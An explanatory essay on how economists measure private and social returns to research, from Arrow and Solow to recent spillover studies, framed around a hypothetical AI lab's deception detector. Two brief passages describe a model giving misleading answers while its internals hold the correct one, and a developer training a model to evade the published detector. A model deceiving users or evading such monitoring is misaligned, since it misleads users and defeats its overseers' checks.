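# Private and social returns to AI safety research, and whether growth accounting can measure them

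## What are private and social returns to research?

The private return to a piece of research is the gain to the organisation that paid for it. The social return is the gain to everyone, including that organisation, minus any harm to others. When the social return is much larger, an organisation that considers only its private return will fund less research than would be best for society. Critics of AI labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) often say that the labs underfund safety research in this way. Checking that claim requires a way to measure the social return. Economists have often tried to measure it for ordinary research using statistics on economic growth.

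Suppose a lab spends $10 million on a method that detects deception in its models, meaning cases where a model gives a user a misleading answer although its internal computations carry the correct one. The lab can now sell a more trustworthy product and spends less on cleaning up after incidents, which is worth $2 million a year to it. It also publishes the method. Rival labs copy it, their customers get more honest answers at no extra charge, and people who have never used any of these models run a slightly lower risk of fraud or worse. Put the gains to all these other people at $3 million a year. (The figures are invented.)

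The rate of return is the yearly gain per unit of money spent, so the private rate here is 20 percent and the social rate is 50 percent. The $3 million is a spillover, an effect of the research on people or firms that did not pay for it. Appropriability is how much of the benefit of its own research a funder can capture, and this lab captures two fifths.

Spillovers can also do harm. Another developer might train a model against the published detector and end up with one whose deception the detector misses. And if part of the lab's $2 million comes from customers it took from a rival, the rival's lost profit must be subtracted from the social return. So the social return need not exceed the private one, though economists think it does for most research.

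A yearly rate of return doesn't account for how long the gains last. The benefit-cost ratio does, because it divides the present value of all gains by the present value of the cost. If the detector works for ten years and future gains are discounted at 5 percent a year, the ratio is about 1.5 for the lab and 3.9 for society. If new kinds of model make the detector useless after three years, which is not a pessimistic assumption in this field, the yearly rates are still 20 and 50 percent, but the ratios fall to about 0.5 for the lab and 1.4 for society. The lab then turns down a project that would have benefited society.

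The detector is a piece of AI safety research, which means research meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Much of it falls under two headings:

- Alignment research works on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A training method that makes deceptive answers rarer would count.
- Interpretability research works on how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. Nobody writes those computations by hand. They come out of training as billions of numbers, and researchers have to work out afterwards what the numbers do. A detector that reads a model's internal state for signs of deception would draw on this work.

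Capability research, by contrast, is meant to make AI systems able to do more, such as writing longer programs or proving harder theorems. These labels are based on a project's purpose, and a project can have more than one.

### Why markets underfund research

Two economists with ties to the RAND Corporation gave the underfunding argument its modern form. In "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959), Richard Nelson pointed out that basic research, which aims at knowledge rather than a particular product, tends to produce useful results in areas its funder never planned for. A firm profits from those results only if its own product lines can use them. Kenneth Arrow then analyzed the problem for invention in general in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962).

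Kenneth Arrow treated invention as the production of information. Once information exists, sharing it costs next to nothing, so the best use of it is to let everyone have it free, but that gives nobody a reason to produce it. It is also hard to keep others from using it. A buyer can copy it and undercut the seller, a firm that uses it in a product reveals part of it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Selling it is difficult even when the buyer is honest, because he cannot tell what the information is worth until he has it, and by then he has no need to pay. Research is also risky, and firms cannot easily insure against failure, since a policy that paid out on failed projects would weaken the incentive to succeed.

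Arrow gives the example of a metal that elaborate tests show to be heat-resistant. Everyone who uses the metal for that property owes the discoverer something. In principle, so does an inventor who then tests chemically related metals, and so do the people who benefit from what that inventor finds. No workable patent law could collect all those debts. Interpretability research is much the same, because a lab that works out how one model stores a certain kind of fact shows every other research group where to look but cannot charge them for it.

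He therefore concluded that a free enterprise economy will underinvest in research, and most of all in basic research, whose results serve only as an input to other research. His argument also implies that stronger ownership is an imperfect remedy, because to the extent that a firm keeps the value of its research to itself, other people use the research less than they should. For example, a lab that keeps its deception detector secret may raise its private return, but it lowers the social return.

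The size of the gap also depends on the invention. Arrow considers an inventor who finds a cheaper way to make a product and charges a competitive industry a royalty for using it. If the saving is modest, the inventor can set the royalty equal to the whole saving, so the product's price stays the same and the inventor collects the entire benefit. If the saving is drastic, the most profitable royalty leaves the price below its old level, and customers receive a benefit that the inventor cannot charge for. Arrow tentatively interprets this as a bias against major inventions.

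His remedy was for government, or some other body not guided by profit and loss, to fund research until the last dollar does as much good there as it would elsewhere. He thought this calculation would be very shaky, and that the best anyone could probably do was estimate future rates of return from past ones and adjust spending accordingly. He cited Zvi Griliches's 1958 study of hybrid corn as an encouraging start. A good deal of later work on returns to research in effect follows his suggestion. The approach suits fields with a long record, such as agricultural research, better than AI safety, which has a short one.

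Nelson later revised parts of this account. In 1959 he had assumed that nobody could patent a law of nature or a natural phenomenon. By the time he wrote *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (Nelson, 2006), inventors held patents on isolated genes and purified proteins, and he worried that the owners of such patents could shut out competing researchers. He had also half believed that basic researchers work with no thought of practical use, but changed his mind after studying the transistor. He now held that most modern science, including computer science, belongs to fields with a practical purpose at their centre. Interpretability research looks like a clear case, since researchers want to understand models and the labs that employ them want to use what they learn. It is therefore a better private investment than the 1959 account of basic research would imply.

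Nelson also regretted that he and Arrow had not seen the problem with assuming that well-behaved probabilities could describe the uncertainty of research. In many real cases, nobody had imagined the path the work would take, let alone put odds on it.

### What Salter and Martin found

Economists and policy researchers spent the following decades trying to measure the benefits. The standard survey of their work is *The economic benefits of publicly funded basic research* (Salter and Martin, 2001), from SPRU, the science policy unit at the University of Sussex. It sorts the evidence into econometric studies, surveys and case studies, assesses how good that evidence is, and discusses what it implies for the case for government funding.

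Most estimates of rates of return come from econometric studies, which are statistical analyses of large data sets. In surveys, researchers ask the people who use research what they got from it. Edwin Mansfield asked research managers at American firms how many of their new products and processes had depended on recent academic work, and concluded that without it, about a tenth would not have been developed or would have been significantly delayed. Case studies trace a single innovation back through everything that contributed to it. *The benefits from publicly funded research* (Martin and Tang, 2007), which extends an earlier review, identifies weaknesses in both surveys and case studies. Surveys mostly reach large firms and rely on managers whose knowledge may be incomplete, while case studies mostly cover innovations that succeeded.

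Salter and Martin group the benefits into six categories, and Martin and Tang count seven:

- a larger stock of useful knowledge
- skilled graduates and researchers
- new scientific instruments and methods
- networks and social interaction
- a greater capacity to solve problems
- new firms
- "social knowledge", such as the groundwork that social science provides for national statistics and public policy

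The list matters because econometric studies tend to treat research as a source of useful knowledge and leave out the other items. Martin (2007), in *Assessing the Impact of Basic Research on Society and the Economy*, a lecture that draws on the review, says that training graduates is arguably the main effect of academic research and is very difficult to quantify. For example, a doctoral student may learn interpretability at a university and then take a job at an AI lab. The university's paper is in the public record, but no one records the student's skill as a return on the grant, even though it may well be worth more than the paper.

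Salter and Martin accept that the econometric methods have limitations, but still think the figures point to very substantial benefits. According to Martin, the studies have tended to cover successful research programmes, make unrealistic assumptions about how innovation works, and ignore everything besides research that goes into a new product. He calls the last of these the attribution problem. A firm that brings out a new drug has also paid for market research, trial and error and a sales force, and there is no obvious rule for dividing the profit between these and the research. Benefits can also take decades to arrive, and often arrive in another country. Martin and Tang call attempts to add up all the benefits and compare them with the original spending "doomed to failure". This is in some tension with their confidence that the benefits justify considerable public investment. The two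 views are compatible if the published rates are read as evidence that some channels yield high returns, and not as a measure of the total.

### The residual is a different quantity

Martin reports that the social rate of return to industrial research is typically double the private rate. He also discusses early growth models, such as the one Robert Solow published in 1957. Solow and others attributed the residual, the part of economic growth that labour and capital inputs could not account for, to technological change. Martin rightly does not equate the residual with the social return, though readers easily confuse the two results.

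The social rate of return is the gain per unit of money spent on research. The residual alone is not enough to calculate it, because the residual is a growth rate for a whole economy and does not show how much was spent on research or how much of the growth research caused. In an economy with an output of $1,000 billion, a residual of 1 percent is $10 billion of extra yearly output that capital and labour do not explain. If research spending was $20 billion and research caused all of the extra output, its social rate of return was 50 percent. If research caused a third, and better schooling and management caused the rest, the return was about 17 percent with the same residual.

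*The Economics of Invention* (Nelson 1959), a survey, describes Solow's finding that growth in capital equipment explained only 13 percent of the rise in American output per worker between 1910 and 1950. Solow stressed that the other 87 percent came not only from better technology but also from a better workforce, a better allocation of resources and many other factors. Nelson added that invention may also account for some of the 13 percent, because most inventions raise productivity only once a firm has built them into new plant and machinery, which makes more capital hard to separate from better technology.

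Estimating a social return from growth data therefore also requires a model that ties research to output. *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (Charles Jones and John Williams, 1997) builds its model from two relationships, one for how an economy produces new ideas and one for how it turns ideas and other inputs into goods. The model's advantage is that it needs no particular assumptions about market structure or the patent system, though it does depend on both relationships being right.

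### When a firm pays for the research

Salter and Martin's review covers publicly funded basic research, whereas AI labs themselves fund much of the research on AI safety, and some of it is quite applied. The underfunding argument also holds for research that companies fund. Joe Mattey, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, explains that when other firms free-ride on a company's product improvements, the social return rises but the private return does not, so society can gain by making the research cheaper for the company, for instance through a tax credit.

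A government that funds a university doesn't need to make a profit, so it can simply ask whether the benefits to everyone justify the cost. In a lab, the private return partly determines which projects happen. The shortfall in research is therefore probably worst where a lab can capture the least of the benefit, and small or absent for work that customers will pay for. An average rate of return across all safety research would hide that difference. It would also mislead anyone thinking of subsidising a lab, because a subsidy achieves little if it pays for work the lab was going to do anyway.

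Social returns also depend on how openly findings are shared. Nelson preferred universities and public laboratories for basic research because they are much more likely to make their findings fully public, and rates of return estimated for public research reflect that openness. An AI lab that builds a deception detector can publish it, share it with a few partners, or keep it private. The research costs the same in each case, but the spillovers differ, so a rate estimated for publicly funded science may be badly off for a lab that publishes little.

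Mattey adds another caution that bears on safety. Economists usually estimate spillovers by comparing how research affects the productivity of the firm that paid for it with how it affects the productivity of every firm that could benefit. He thinks this sort of accounting fails for research into certain public goods, such as national defence and nuclear technology, because such work alters politics, the environment and individual lives as well as the economy. Standard economic methods, he writes for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, are "incapable of evaluating the net benefits of such research".

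## How does growth accounting get from a residual to a return on research?

Economists first subtract the contributions of capital and labour from output growth, which leaves the residual. They then work out how much of the residual past research explains, and compare that gain with what the research cost. Robert Solow gave the subtraction its standard form in 1957. Zvi Griliches, who wrote the hybrid corn study that Arrow cited, set out the link to research in 1979. A more recent shortcut calculates a benefit-cost ratio for all research combined directly from the growth of income per person.

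### Solow's decomposition

Solow started from a production function, an equation for how much output an economy gets from its inputs:

Y = A × F(K, L)

Here Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is the level of productivity. If A rises by 1 percent, the same machines and workers produce 1 percent more.

Suppose only capital grows. The extra output is the extra capital times capital's marginal product, meaning the output that one more unit of capital adds. As a percentage of total output, that comes to

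(marginal product of capital × K ÷ Y) × capital growth

Nobody observes marginal products directly, so Solow needed a substitute. The lecture handout *Notes for Solow (1957)* lists his two fundamental assumptions. One is that each input earns its marginal product, as it would under perfect competition. The term in brackets is then the income of capital's owners divided by output, or capital's share of income, a figure that national statistics supply. The other is constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both inputs doubles output. The two shares then add up to one, so if capital's share is a, labour's is 1 − a. Whatever growth remains must come from A:

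residual = output growth − a × capital growth − (1 − a) × labour growth

In an economy where *a* is 0.35, suppose output grows by 3 percent in a year, capital by 4 percent and labour by 0.8 percent. Capital accounts for 1.4 points of the growth (0.35 × 4) and labour for 0.52 (0.65 × 0.8). The residual is 1.08 points, a little over a third of the total.

A is whatever makes the equation balance, not a measurement of technology, so any mistake about the inputs ends up in it. If better schooling makes each hour of work 0.5 percent more productive every year, and the statistics count only hours, then about a third of a percentage point of the 1.08 comes from education.

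A year before Solow, Moses Abramovitz did a similar calculation for the United States in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870* (1956), comparing the decade 1869–78 with 1944–53. Output per person had roughly quadrupled. Hours worked per person had fallen slightly and capital per person had tripled, so combined inputs per person had risen only 14 percent. Productivity must therefore have risen by about 250 percent. Using the 1870s as the base for weighting the inputs cut that to 175 percent, which is still most of the growth. Since economists knew little about why productivity rises, Abramovitz called the result "some sort of measure of our ignorance about the causes of economic growth".

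Abramovitz also thought the figure was probably too high. Teenagers and old men had become a smaller part of the workforce, so an average hour of work was probably worth more. The usual definition of capital left out spending on health, education and research. And an economy with twelve times the output may be more efficient just because it is bigger. He still expected a large unexplained part to remain after these corrections. He hoped economists could eventually credit some of it to research and education, by tracing how investment in knowledge leads to gains for society. He attributed the rest to the gradual growth of practical know-how that nobody had deliberately paid for.

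### From research spending to a rate of return

In Solow's equation, productivity rises without anyone paying for it. Griliches (1979), in *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth*, added a third input, the state of technical knowledge, which depends partly on past research and development (R&D). To measure it, economists build up a knowledge stock in much the same way as they measure capital:

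this year's stock = last year's stock − depreciation + new research spending

If a firm starts the year with a stock of $100 million, loses 15 percent of it to depreciation and adds $20 million in new spending, it ends the year with $105 million. Its gross spending was $20 million, but its net spending, the amount by which the stock grew, was $5 million.

Researchers next estimate the elasticity of output to this stock, the percentage by which output rises when the stock rises by 1 percent. They compare firms, industries, countries or years to see whether output rises more where the knowledge stock rises more, holding capital and labour constant. An elasticity estimated from firm-level data mostly reflects what each firm gains from its own research, while one estimated for a whole industry also includes what firms gain by learning from each other.

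Converting the elasticity to a rate of return takes one line:

rate of return = elasticity × output ÷ knowledge stock

Suppose the elasticity is 0.08 and the stock is worth 20 percent of yearly output. If yearly output is $1,000 billion, the stock is $200 billion. Adding 1 percent to it costs $2 billion and raises yearly output by 0.08 percent, or $0.8 billion, which is a return of 40 percent a year. If net research spending is 2.5 percent of output, or $25 billion, it adds $10 billion to yearly output, or 1 point of growth. Research would then account for nearly all of the 1.08-point residual.

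That result depends heavily on measuring research spending net of depreciation. At 15 percent depreciation, just replacing obsolete knowledge would take 3 percent of output, so this economy would have to spend 5.5 percent of its output on research, about twice the American share. If the stock instead grew at 3 percent a year, in line with output, research would add only 0.24 points to growth (0.08 × 3). The rate of return would still be 40 percent, so research can have a high return and still explain only a small part of the residual.

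### The Jones and Summers shortcut

The knowledge stock and its elasticity are hard to estimate, and one way round the problem is to do without them. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, compared the whole research bill of the United States with the whole growth of its income per person. (This is Benjamin Jones, not the Charles Jones who built the 1997 model with John Williams.) Their formula is

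benefit-cost ratio = (growth rate ÷ discount rate) ÷ research share of output

Growth accounting converts the residual into a return on research through a thought experiment in which a country stops all research for one year, then resumes with exactly the same projects. The country saves a year's research spending, about 2.7 percent of output. But it reaches every later level of productivity a year late, so in each future year it is 1.8 percent poorer than it would have been. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a permanent loss of 1.8 percent has a present value of 36 percent of one year's output. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives 13.3, so a dollar of research brings society about $13 of benefits.

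Strictly speaking, the loss is larger than 36 percent because output will grow. But the pause also delays all later research spending by a year, which raises the saving in the same proportion, so the ratio stays at 13.3.

The same figures imply a rate of return of 67 percent (1.8 ÷ 2.7). Unlike the interest on a savings account, this return doesn't compound. Alston and Pardey show in *Reassessing Research Returns* what would happen if it did. They took 48 percent, the average estimate for American agricultural research, and applied it to the $1.21 billion of US public spending on that research in 1980. By 2000 the benefits of that one year's spending would have been worth $3 trillion, more than 20 years of the country's agricultural output. The farmers and consumers who receive the benefits usually can't reinvest them at 48 percent. A benefit-cost ratio at an ordinary discount rate is easier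 to interpret, although it depends on the rate chosen. Jones and Summers get a ratio of 67 at a discount rate of 1 percent and 9.5 at 7 percent.

The shortcut's great advantage is its coverage. Total research spending includes the failures, which case studies tend to miss. When one firm's new product only takes customers from another, national income doesn't rise, so the calculation doesn't count a benefit. The calculation also includes discoveries that produced a return only because they led to other discoveries.

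The price of this coverage is a strong assumption, that without research income per person would stop growing. Benefits also arrive immediately in the basic version, and nobody has to buy new equipment to get them. Jones and Summers relax each assumption in turn, with these results:

| Change to the calculation | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3 |
| Benefits start after 10 years | 8.1 |
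| Benefits start after 20 years | 4.9 |
| Remove the growth due to extra capital per person | 8.9 |
| Count net private investment as a cost of innovation | 5.3 |
| Count all investment that raises capital per person as a cost | 4.0 |
| Credit half of growth to other causes | 6.7 |

A delay of D years multiplies the ratio by e^(−(r − g) × D), where r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate. The growth rate is included because a later benefit applies to a larger economy. Jones and Summers set r − g at 5 percent, which implies a discount rate of 6.8 percent rather than the 5 percent in their basic calculation. If the discount rate were 5 percent throughout, a 20-year delay would reduce the ratio to about 7 instead of 4.9. Their middle estimate of the delay, averaged over basic research, applied research and product development, is 6.5 years.

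There are two ways to allow for capital. One is to credit research with only part of growth. In the standard growth model, about a third of the growth in income per person comes from giving each person more capital to work with. If research produces only the other two thirds, the ratio falls by a third. The other is to count investment as a cost, because many inventions may be useless until someone builds them into equipment, such as a faster chip design into a computer. Adding net private investment of 4 percent of output to the 2.7 percent for research cuts the ratio to 5.3.

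Growth from other sources is harder to measure. Workers get better at a job by doing it, and people have useful ideas on the way to work. At the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, productivity rose without any apparent investment. Jones and Summers suggest multiplying the ratio by the share of growth that depends on investment, which readers have to estimate themselves.

With both a 10-year delay and the one-third deduction for capital, the ratio is about 5.4. If research caused only half of the remaining growth, it is 2.7. Research would still pay for itself unless it caused less than about a fifth of that growth. Other corrections would raise the ratio, because official statistics probably overstate inflation and income per person leaves out most of the value of longer lives. Jones and Summers conservatively estimate a return of about $5 per dollar, and get more than $20 with some of the upward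 corrections. It is hard to get a ratio below one from their method without assuming that research has very little to do with growth, and the method cannot test that assumption.

All of these are average returns, but someone deciding whether to fund more research wants the marginal return, the gain from the next dollar. The two are equal in early models of research-driven growth, because doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. But there is good evidence that countries need ever more research to keep productivity growing at the same pace. Allowing for this, Jones and Summers get marginal ratios between 3.7 and 11.4. The lowest figure assumes that doubling research effort produces only 17 percent more innovation.

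The average of 13.3 also covers everything from basic physics to minor product improvements, and Jones and Summers leave open which kinds of research have the highest returns. A safety researcher therefore can't assume that the same figure applies to safety research.

### What each step assumes

- **Solow's decomposition** needs input prices that reflect marginal products, constant returns to scale, and price indices that correctly separate real growth from inflation.
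- **The knowledge stock** needs all of that, plus known lags and depreciation, research spending that is not itself caused by growth, and data that count research inputs only once.
- **The Jones and Summers calculation** needs no estimated elasticity, but it does need correct price indices, the average delay, a full count of the costs, and the share of growth that research caused.

Input prices often fail the test. If Solow's assumptions held, a change in demand would not change the residual. *Invariance Properties of Solow's Productivity Residual* reports that this prediction fails in a great many industries, apparently because of increasing returns and market power. If a 1 percent rise in both inputs raises output by 1.1 percent, capital and labour in the worked example account for 2.11 points of growth instead of 1.92, and the residual falls from 1.08 to 0.89. An economist who ignored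 increasing returns would wrongly attribute the 0.19-point difference to better technology.

Statisticians calculate real output by dividing sales by a price index, so if the index doesn't capture an improvement in a product, measured output leaves it out too. In a hypothetical example from Griliches, customers buy 8,000 rolls of colour film a year at $1 each, which is also the cost of making one. Then someone develops a much better film that costs no more to produce.

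Suppose NASA is the developer and lets every manufacturer use the invention for free. The price stays at $1 and sales rise to 10,000 rolls. Output and inputs both rise by a quarter, so measured productivity doesn't change. Now suppose a private inventor holds a secure patent. The most profitable price is about $5, industry revenue rises from $8,000 to $28,050 with no rise in costs, and measured productivity rises by 250 percent. The film is the same in both cases, but society gains more when the invention is free to use. An AI lab that publishes its deception detector is in NASA's position because it also gives its invention away.

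If another industry buys the film to make something else, the gain can still appear in that industry's productivity, provided statisticians measure its output well, which they often don't. In defence, space and health, they largely measured output by the cost of inputs, so research could not raise measured productivity however well it worked. Griliches estimated that such areas accounted for about half of all reported R&D.

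Lags are a problem because researchers usually have to assume how long they are. For commercial research, Griliches expected the effect to peak after about three to five years, with little of the firm's private advantage left after ten. Agricultural research seems to take much longer. According to Alston and Pardey, it affects productivity for at least 30 years and perhaps forever, yet most studies had allowed for far less. A study that looks back only ten years credits recent research with the effects of work done decades ago, and makes the benefits seem to arrive sooner than they did. Both errors tend to raise the estimated return. In the statistical studies that Alston and Pardey tabulate, the average return is 95 percent where the assumed lag is under 15 years, and 60 percent where it is over 30.

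Depreciation is just as uncertain. Hall (2005), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, estimated it for American manufacturing firms in two ways. Data on production suggested a rate near zero, while data on the firms' market value suggested 20 to 40 percent a year. The conventional assumption is 15 percent. One might hope that the choice doesn't matter, because Hall and Mairesse (1995), in *Exploring the relationship between R&D and productivity in French manufacturing firms*, found that it makes little difference to the elasticity. But it makes a big difference to the rate of return, which also depends on the size of the stock. Here is the calculation for an economy that spends 2.7 percent of output on research, with an elasticity of 0.08 and a stock that grows by 3 percent a year:

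| Yearly depreciation | Knowledge stock as a share of output | Return before depreciation | Return after depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 9% | 9% |
| 15% | 15% | 53% | 38% |
| 40% | 6% | 127% | 87% |

Estimating a social return calls for a lower depreciation rate than estimating a private one. When a rival learns a firm's secret, the firm loses an advantage, but the knowledge is as useful as before. The social elasticity should also be higher, since it includes the rival's gains. Griliches thought there was little evidence on how fast knowledge loses its value to society.

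Some studies avoid building a stock by relating productivity growth directly to research spending as a share of output. In effect, they treat all research spending as net. Hall warns that early estimates of this kind are much too low. In the example with a 40 percent return, such studies would divide 1 point of growth by gross spending of 5.5 percent instead of net spending of 2.5 percent, and get a return of 18 percent.

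Research and output can also rise together even if the research achieves nothing, because a firm with booming sales can afford a bigger laboratory, and a firm that expects a boom may build one in advance. Griliches warned that a careless study could report the effect of output on R&D as the effect of R&D on output. Long records help because researchers can relate today's output to research from years earlier, and some later studies use changes in tax rules that altered research budgets for reasons unrelated to a firm's prospects. Separating cause from effect is even harder for whole economies, because capital, labour and research have tended to grow together and there is only one history to study.

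Double counting also distorts the estimates. The statistics already include researchers in labour and their equipment in capital, so adding a knowledge stock counts the same spending again. Suppose two firms each employ 100 people and produce the same amount. The first has everybody in production, while the second has 10 people in a laboratory, whose past work lets the other 90 produce as much as the first firm's 100. In the data, both firms get the same output from the same labour, so the research appears worthless. Hall estimates that this error lowers many published elasticities by roughly 0.03 to 0.10. If the 0.08 in the worked example had this flaw, the true elasticity would be 0.11 to 0.18, and the return would be 55 to 90 percent instead of 40. Crediting the residual itself to research causes the same problem. Economists have already subtracted the researchers' wages as a labour input,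 so what remains is a gain above the normal return on those inputs.

Even perfect data on inputs would not show whose research deserves the credit. Alston and Pardey describe an attempt to estimate what wheat varieties bred at CIMMYT, an international research centre in Mexico, were worth to farmers in the United States. The researchers had the complete pedigree of every important American variety and yields from experimental plots, but they still had to choose a rule for dividing the credit between the breeder of today's wheat and the breeders of its parents and grandparents. The rule that most favoured recent American breeders gave a benefit-cost ratio of 49 for the United States government's support of the centre's wheat programme, while other rules gave ratios as high as 199.

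## How large is the gap between private and social returns in ordinary research?

When a company pays for research, society's return is usually two to four times the company's own. Martin puts the typical private return to industrial research at 20 to 30 percent a year and the typical social return at 40 to 60 percent. A more recent study of American firms found a private return of 14 percent and a social return of 58 percent. Governments rarely sell what they discover, so economists mostly estimate only the social return to public research. Their estimates range from about 20 percent to more than 200 percent.

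Part of that spread arises because economists use two kinds of rate. Statistical studies usually report the yearly gain per dollar spent. Case studies and surveys mostly report an internal rate of return, the interest rate at which the present value of the benefits equals the cost. The two rates agree if the benefits start at once and last forever. If a dollar of research brings 50 cents a year forever, but only after a ten-year delay, the yearly gain is still 50 percent while the internal rate is about 14 percent.

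### Hybrid corn and industrial innovations

Griliches's 1958 study of hybrid corn compared the value of the extra corn with what public and private bodies had spent on developing it. *Publicly Funded Science and the Productivity of the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Cockburn and Henderson 2001) lists the social return as 35 to 40 percent a year. (Martin's table has 20 to 40 percent, probably because it merges corn with hybrid sorghum, which Cockburn and Henderson list separately at 20 percent.) Griliches's study gives no matching figure for what the funders earned.

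In 1977, Edwin Mansfield and colleagues published case studies of 17 industrial innovations. For each one, they compared the innovator's profit with the gain to everyone, including customers who paid less or got a better product. The median private return was 25 percent, and the median social return was 56 percent.

Seventeen innovations can't represent all of industry. Case studies also have trouble with knowledge spillovers, because it is much easier to find the people who bought a new product than to find every firm that learned something from it and used the lesson elsewhere.

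### Shared knowledge and stolen business

Other firms working on similar technology learn from a firm's research, as Arrow expected. But the research also takes customers from firms that sell similar products, which economists call business stealing. If business stealing were the larger effect, companies might be doing too much research, like countries in an arms race. A study that lumps all other firms together measures only the combined effect.

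*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separates these two effects by measuring how close each pair of firms is in technology and in product markets. Technological closeness depends on how much the two firms' patents overlap across the patent office's classes. Two firms with the same mix of patents score 1, and two with no class in common score 0. If one firm has all its patents in batteries and another has half in batteries and half in displays, they score about 0.7. Closeness in product markets is measured the same way, using sales by industry instead of patents.

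Each firm then has two pools of outside research, a technology pool and a pool of rivals' research. A neighbour with a knowledge stock of $100 million and a technology score of 0.7 adds $70 million to the firm's technology pool. If the two sell nothing in the same industry, the neighbour adds nothing to the rivals' pool. Because the two pools often differ, economists can see what happens to a firm when one grows faster than the other.

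To avoid mistaking a shared rise in demand for a spillover, Bloom and his coauthors used changes in federal and state tax incentives for research. For 1981 to 2001, the social return in their sample of 705 listed American firms was 55 percent and the private return was 21 percent.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century*, repeated the exercise with 1,985 firms and data up to 2015. They put the social return at 58 percent and the private return at 14 percent. An earlier version, *Have R&D Spillovers Changed* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018), gives the arithmetic:

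private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.043) = 13.6 percent

social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7 percent

The 2.345 is the typical firm's yearly output divided by its knowledge stock. The other numbers are elasticities. If a firm's knowledge stock grows by 1 percent, its own output rises by 0.015 percent through higher productivity. The 0.231 is the corresponding effect on other firms that use similar technology. The 0.043 represents sales taken from rivals. It is half of 0.086, the percentage by which a firm's market value falls when its rivals' research grows by 1 percent. The calculation assumes that half of this loss comes from lost sales and half from lower prices.

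Rivals' research had no clear effect on a firm's productivity, which makes sense if a firm that loses customers still knows how to make its product. About three quarters of the private return (0.043 out of 0.058) is therefore business taken from rivals. This gives firms a reason to do research but is worth nothing to society, so the social return excludes it. Most of society's gain from a firm's research goes to other firms.

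The ratio of four to one may be too high. Both rates are before depreciation, and subtracting the conventional 15 percent a year would wipe out the private return of 13.6 percent. Firms are unlikely to keep spending on research that earns them nothing, so the estimate of the private return is probably too low. A likely reason is double counting, since the employment figures probably include researchers. Hall's correction for this adds 0.03 to 0.10 to the elasticity of a firm's own output. That would raise the private return to between 21 and 37 percent, and the social return to between 65 and 81 percent. The ratio would then be between about two and three, although the difference would still be 44 percentage points.

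The formulas also treat all firms as having the same sales, research and connections to other firms. But Bloom and colleagues found that smaller firms' research has a lower social return, because more of it is in technological niches where few others can use the results. The sample contains only listed companies that had applied for a patent, so it provides little evidence about start-ups or about knowledge that spreads through published papers.

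Lucking and colleagues estimate that the social return was about the same in 2015 (60 percent) as in 1985 (63 percent), with a dip in the late 1990s. Positive spillovers seemed larger from 1995 to 2004, mostly in the data on market value. The economists suspect that investors' enthusiasm during the dot-com boom was responsible.

### Asking firms what they owe to universities

The best-known figure for academic research comes from the Mansfield survey, published in 1991, of 76 manufacturers in seven industries. It found that about a tenth of the new products and processes these firms introduced between 1975 and 1985 depended on recent academic work, meaning they would have taken at least a year longer without it. In 1985, these products brought in about 3 percent of the industries' sales, and the processes saved about 1 percent of their costs.

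Mansfield compared the resulting benefits with what the world had spent on academic research seven years earlier, the average delay his firms reported. He assumed the benefits would last eight years, because the firms thought they would have made the same innovations after about nine years anyway. He also deducted a generous return on the firms' own investment in turning the research into products. He estimated an internal rate of return of 28 percent.

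The 28 percent return on academic research is half the social return Lucking and colleagues found for company research, but it is an internal rate of return and theirs is not. With Mansfield's timing, it means that a dollar of academic research produced about $1.43 of benefits a year for eight years, starting in the seventh year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the benefit-cost ratio is about 7.

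The administration of George H. W. Bush cited the 28 percent estimate in support of a $1 billion increase in funding for basic research. A committee of Congress then asked the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) whether the estimate could support that use. In the CBO's response, *A Review of Edwin Mansfield's Estimate of the Rate of Return*, Webre (1993) concluded that the estimate probably had the right order of magnitude but was of little use in setting a budget.

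Some of the errors Webre identified make the estimate too low. Mansfield counted benefits only in the United States but costs worldwide, and he left out the training of students. Other errors make it too high. For example, he left out the cost of the national laboratories that academics often use. By Mansfield's own calculation, correcting a 25 percent understatement of costs would lower the return to 25 percent, so no single mistake of this kind changes the conclusion much. The survey question may matter more. Research managers had to judge how long a product would have taken without the academic work, and Webre thought slightly different wording could have produced much lower figures.

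His main objection would apply even to a perfect estimate. The 28 percent is an average over all academic research, but Congress was deciding whether to fund more. Firms tended to name well-known scientists at leading universities, who already had plenty of funding. An extra grant would more likely go to an unknown researcher early in their career, and Mansfield's survey couldn't show whether it would do more or less good than the average grant. Mansfield had made the same point himself.

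### Following changes in government funding

A newer approach is to track the whole economy after Congress changes research budgets. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023, revised December 2025) classified every major postwar change in research funding at five American agencies, including the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and NASA. They used the historical record to isolate changes that were largely unexpected and had no obvious connection to other causes of productivity growth. They then tracked productivity for up to 15 years after each change, using data from 1948 to 2021.

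For research outside defence, productivity rose slowly, and the effect became clear only after 8 to 15 years. More money for research also led states and cities to build more schools, roads and other infrastructure, which raises productivity too, so the two economists subtracted the infrastructure's contribution. This left an elasticity of about 0.06. Dividing that by the knowledge stock from this research, which averaged 3.9 percent of American output, gives a yearly return of about 150 percent. Their own estimates range from 140 to 210 percent.

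That is two to three times the 67 percent that Jones and Summers calculated for all research together. It also conflicts with the older literature. Webre reported in 1993 that studies of research under federal contract had generally found very low or negative economic returns, and cited the space shuttle as a programme that was hard to justify economically. Yet NASA received the largest share of the extra money in Fieldhouse and Mertens's data. One possible explanation is that the benefits of space research spread widely and late, so earlier studies missed them. Another is that NASA's biggest budgets coincided with an exceptional period of growth that the statistical controls don't fully account for.

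The exact figure should therefore be treated with some caution. An earlier version of *The Returns to Government R&D* gave 150 to 300 percent. The results for defence research were too imprecise to support any conclusion, perhaps because much of the work is secret or because its benefits take longer than 15 years to appear. Other researchers compared several rich countries and found positive spillovers from defence research.

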